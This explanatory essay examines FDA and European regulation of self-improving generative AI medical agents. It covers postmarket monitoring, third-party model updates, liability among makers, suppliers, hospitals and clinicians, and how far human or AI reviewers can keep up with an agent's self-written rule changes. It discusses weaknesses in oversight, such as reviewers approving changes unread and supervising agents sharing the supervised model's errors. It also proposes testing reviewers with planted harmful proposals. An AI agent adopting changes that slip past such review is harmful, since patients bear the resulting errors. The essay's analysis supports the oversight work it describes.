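The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a product is on sale. Makers would repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also expects the change to save companies money. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its argument is serious, especially for a product that will soon differ from the version studied.

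Monitoring detects harm only after patients have been exposed to it, sometimes long after. Collecting enough confirmed cases for even a rough check can take from a few days to more than two years, depending on the size of the hospital and how common the disease is. Relying on monitoring is therefore much more reasonable for common diseases with quick, dependable diagnoses than for rare ones. Requiring the agent to stop learning whenever confirmed cases fall behind schedule could also make this approach safer.

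In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, notes that the FDA has previously offered to rely on later data but has been reluctant to do so in practice. She also sees a conflict with the rules on manufacturers' quality systems, which require new checks when a maker changes a design, because generative AI may change continuously or get worse without any distinct change.

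#### When someone else changes the model

Many generative devices run on a model from another company, which may update it without asking the device maker. The FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such updates. Possible answers include contracts that require notice of updates and technical controls that keep the old version in place. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate both now.

An outside update to the underlying model is especially difficult for a self-improving agent, because the agent's notes and instructions were written for the old model and the new one may respond to them differently. Suppose the old model often missed small nodules, so the agent wrote itself a rule to label anything doubtful a nodule. If the new model already detects small nodules well, the rule may cause many false alarms. The maker would have to retest the new model together with everything the agent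 has learned, and do so separately for each hospital if each has its own memory.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a developer would describe its model's design, training data and known failures, along with its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications, but would still have to prove that their own products are safe. The FDA concedes that model developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

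In the paper, the FDA asks whether agents need extra testing or oversight because they work through many steps alone, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. It does not propose separate rules for agents.

### What the replies disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists.

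Who should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices is disputed. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the companies that make the devices to be responsible, because they argue these companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

Business groups worry more about regulatory burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as a concept but asks for refinements. It warns that badly judged rules could delay useful products, discourage investment or help foreign competitors get ahead. It also asks that the framework exclude software that isn't legally a medical device.

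A third disagreement is over the FDA's powers. Some legal experts question its authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors in the United States, so a federal test modelled on medical qualification invites this objection. The dispute over whether existing rules are enough is older than the paper. After an FDA meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency already had the tools it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its procedures, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

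The providers and the companies may disagree less about monitoring than they appear to. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, someone has to collect more afterwards, and the confirmed diagnoses needed for this are in hospitals' records. The companies can pay for the work and analyse the results, but they can't do it without the hospitals.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later learning, and to counter any such loops that occur. This covers much of the problem of an agent learning from outcomes it has influenced, as when a wrong diagnosis enters the record and becomes training data.

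Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". As in the American plan, changes that the maker determined in advance are exempt, provided they were documented at the first assessment. A recalibration within set limits could be exempt, but a tool the agent invents poses the same problem as in the United States, because the maker cannot document what it has not foreseen.

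Medical AI is generally high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. That body is meant to check compliance with both laws in one procedure. But device law has its own rules on changes, so a change that the AI Act treats as predetermined may still need the body's approval.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Medical agents are already regulated under device law, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the high-risk requirements to medical devices only through that law.

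The United Kingdom is not bound by the AI Act and regulates medical AI mainly through device law. In 2023, its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five nonbinding principles for change control plans. A plan should be narrow, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and maintained throughout the product's life. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and the regulator work through difficult cases, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. A maker that wants to sell a self-improving agent in all three places should probably design one narrow plan that satisfies the strictest regulator.

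### Who answers for a change made inside one hospital

Suppose an agent at one hospital writes a rule about haze on CT scans, and a radiologist there approves it. The supplier of the agent's model then updates the model, which now applies the rule too broadly, and the agent misses a tumour. Each of the four parties controlled part of what went wrong, but none could see all of it.

| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
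|---|---|---|
| Device maker | The agent's design, limits and tests | The hospital's scanners, patients and later diagnoses |
| Model supplier | The underlying model and the timing of updates | What each agent has learned, and how hospitals use it |
| Hospital | Local data, equipment and the choice of approvers | How the model or the maker's code has changed |
| Clinician | The decision about one patient | The effect of a new rule on other patients |

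Under a change control plan, the maker is mainly responsible for changes to the device, even those its software makes automatically at a single site. The maker has to follow the plan, monitor the device and evaluate the finished product, no matter who supplied the model. This supports the providers' argument that a maker selling an agent that can rewrite its own rules should not be able to blame a doctor for failing to spot a bad rule.

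But the maker can't know that a hospital has replaced its scanner unless somebody tells it. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. A reasonable division would make the maker responsible for any change its agent can make, and the hospital responsible for reporting changes in equipment, supplying confirmed diagnoses and keeping to the permitted uses. The clinician would be responsible for decisions about individual patients, but not for the safety of the update. Contracts should set out these responsibilities before the agent starts learning.

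Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the maker's legal duties. The Act is unclear about who has made the modification when the system modifies itself. A hospital that only left learning switched on has a good case that the maker is responsible, but the case is much weaker if hospital staff approved a rule outside the maker's limits.

Some large hospitals would rather take on the responsibility themselves. In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, proposed a separate framework for academic medical centres, which are large hospitals attached to medical schools. There is a reasonable case for this, because these hospitals often have their own engineers, statisticians and ethics boards, and they can check an agent against local diagnoses faster than a distant manufacturer could. European device law already lets hospitals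 make some devices for their own use without the usual certification, under conditions such as the lack of a suitable product on the market.

There are also strong objections. The hospital would make, test and use the agent, so nobody outside would notice if it chose test cases that made the agent look good. Expertise doesn't solve the shortage of patients, since even a famous hospital may need months to confirm enough cases of a disease. Its results also may not apply to a small community hospital that later copies the agent. A separate framework would be easier to defend if it required published results, an outside check of the test set and a full application before the agent was used elsewhere.

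### Whether a person can keep up

Many of these arrangements rely on a person to approve changes. Suppose a clinician needs 20 minutes per change to read the cases behind it, check the wording and look at the test results. If an agent proposes ten changes a day, reviewing them takes three hours and 20 minutes. If it proposes 30, the review takes ten hours, which is more than one clinician can do in a normal working day.

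Even with enough time, the clinician will miss some harmful changes. At ten proposals a day, the clinician reviews 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. If 4% of them (100) are harmful and the clinician catches 80% of those, 20 harmful changes still get through. Approving every proposal unread would be right 96% of the time, so the clinician is likely to get into the habit of approving proposals without checking them.

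Careful reading can also miss faults. A specialist might well have approved MedRSI's texture tool, because measuring the rim of the optic nerve sounds sensible in glaucoma. Only tests on more patients revealed that the tool relied on the camera.

But an agent shouldn't be adopting ten changes a day. A single acceptance test can take about half a year, so a person could spend a whole day reviewing each change that passes. A lack of confirmed diagnoses limits the agent long before a lack of reviewers does, so a hospital whose approvers are overwhelmed is probably adopting changes faster than it can test them.

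It would make more sense for people to approve the limits and for software to enforce them, which is how a change control plan works. Innolitics compares the plan to writing software to pass tests that the FDA has approved in advance. The clinician would then read only the few changes that pass, along with any that affect emergencies or rare, dangerous diseases.

The FDA is asking whether other AI agents could do some of the monitoring after a device is sold. They could read 30 proposals a day, but a supervising agent built on the same model may make the same mistakes as the agent it supervises. In its ideas on testing, the FDA suggests that an AI judge should be as independent of the device maker and the model's developer as a human expert would have to be.

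A hospital can also test its approvers, human or AI. Over a year, it could slip 50 proposals it knows to be harmful into the queue, while blocking them from going live. If the reviewer caught 40, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. A reviewer who caught only 15 would be providing very little protection.
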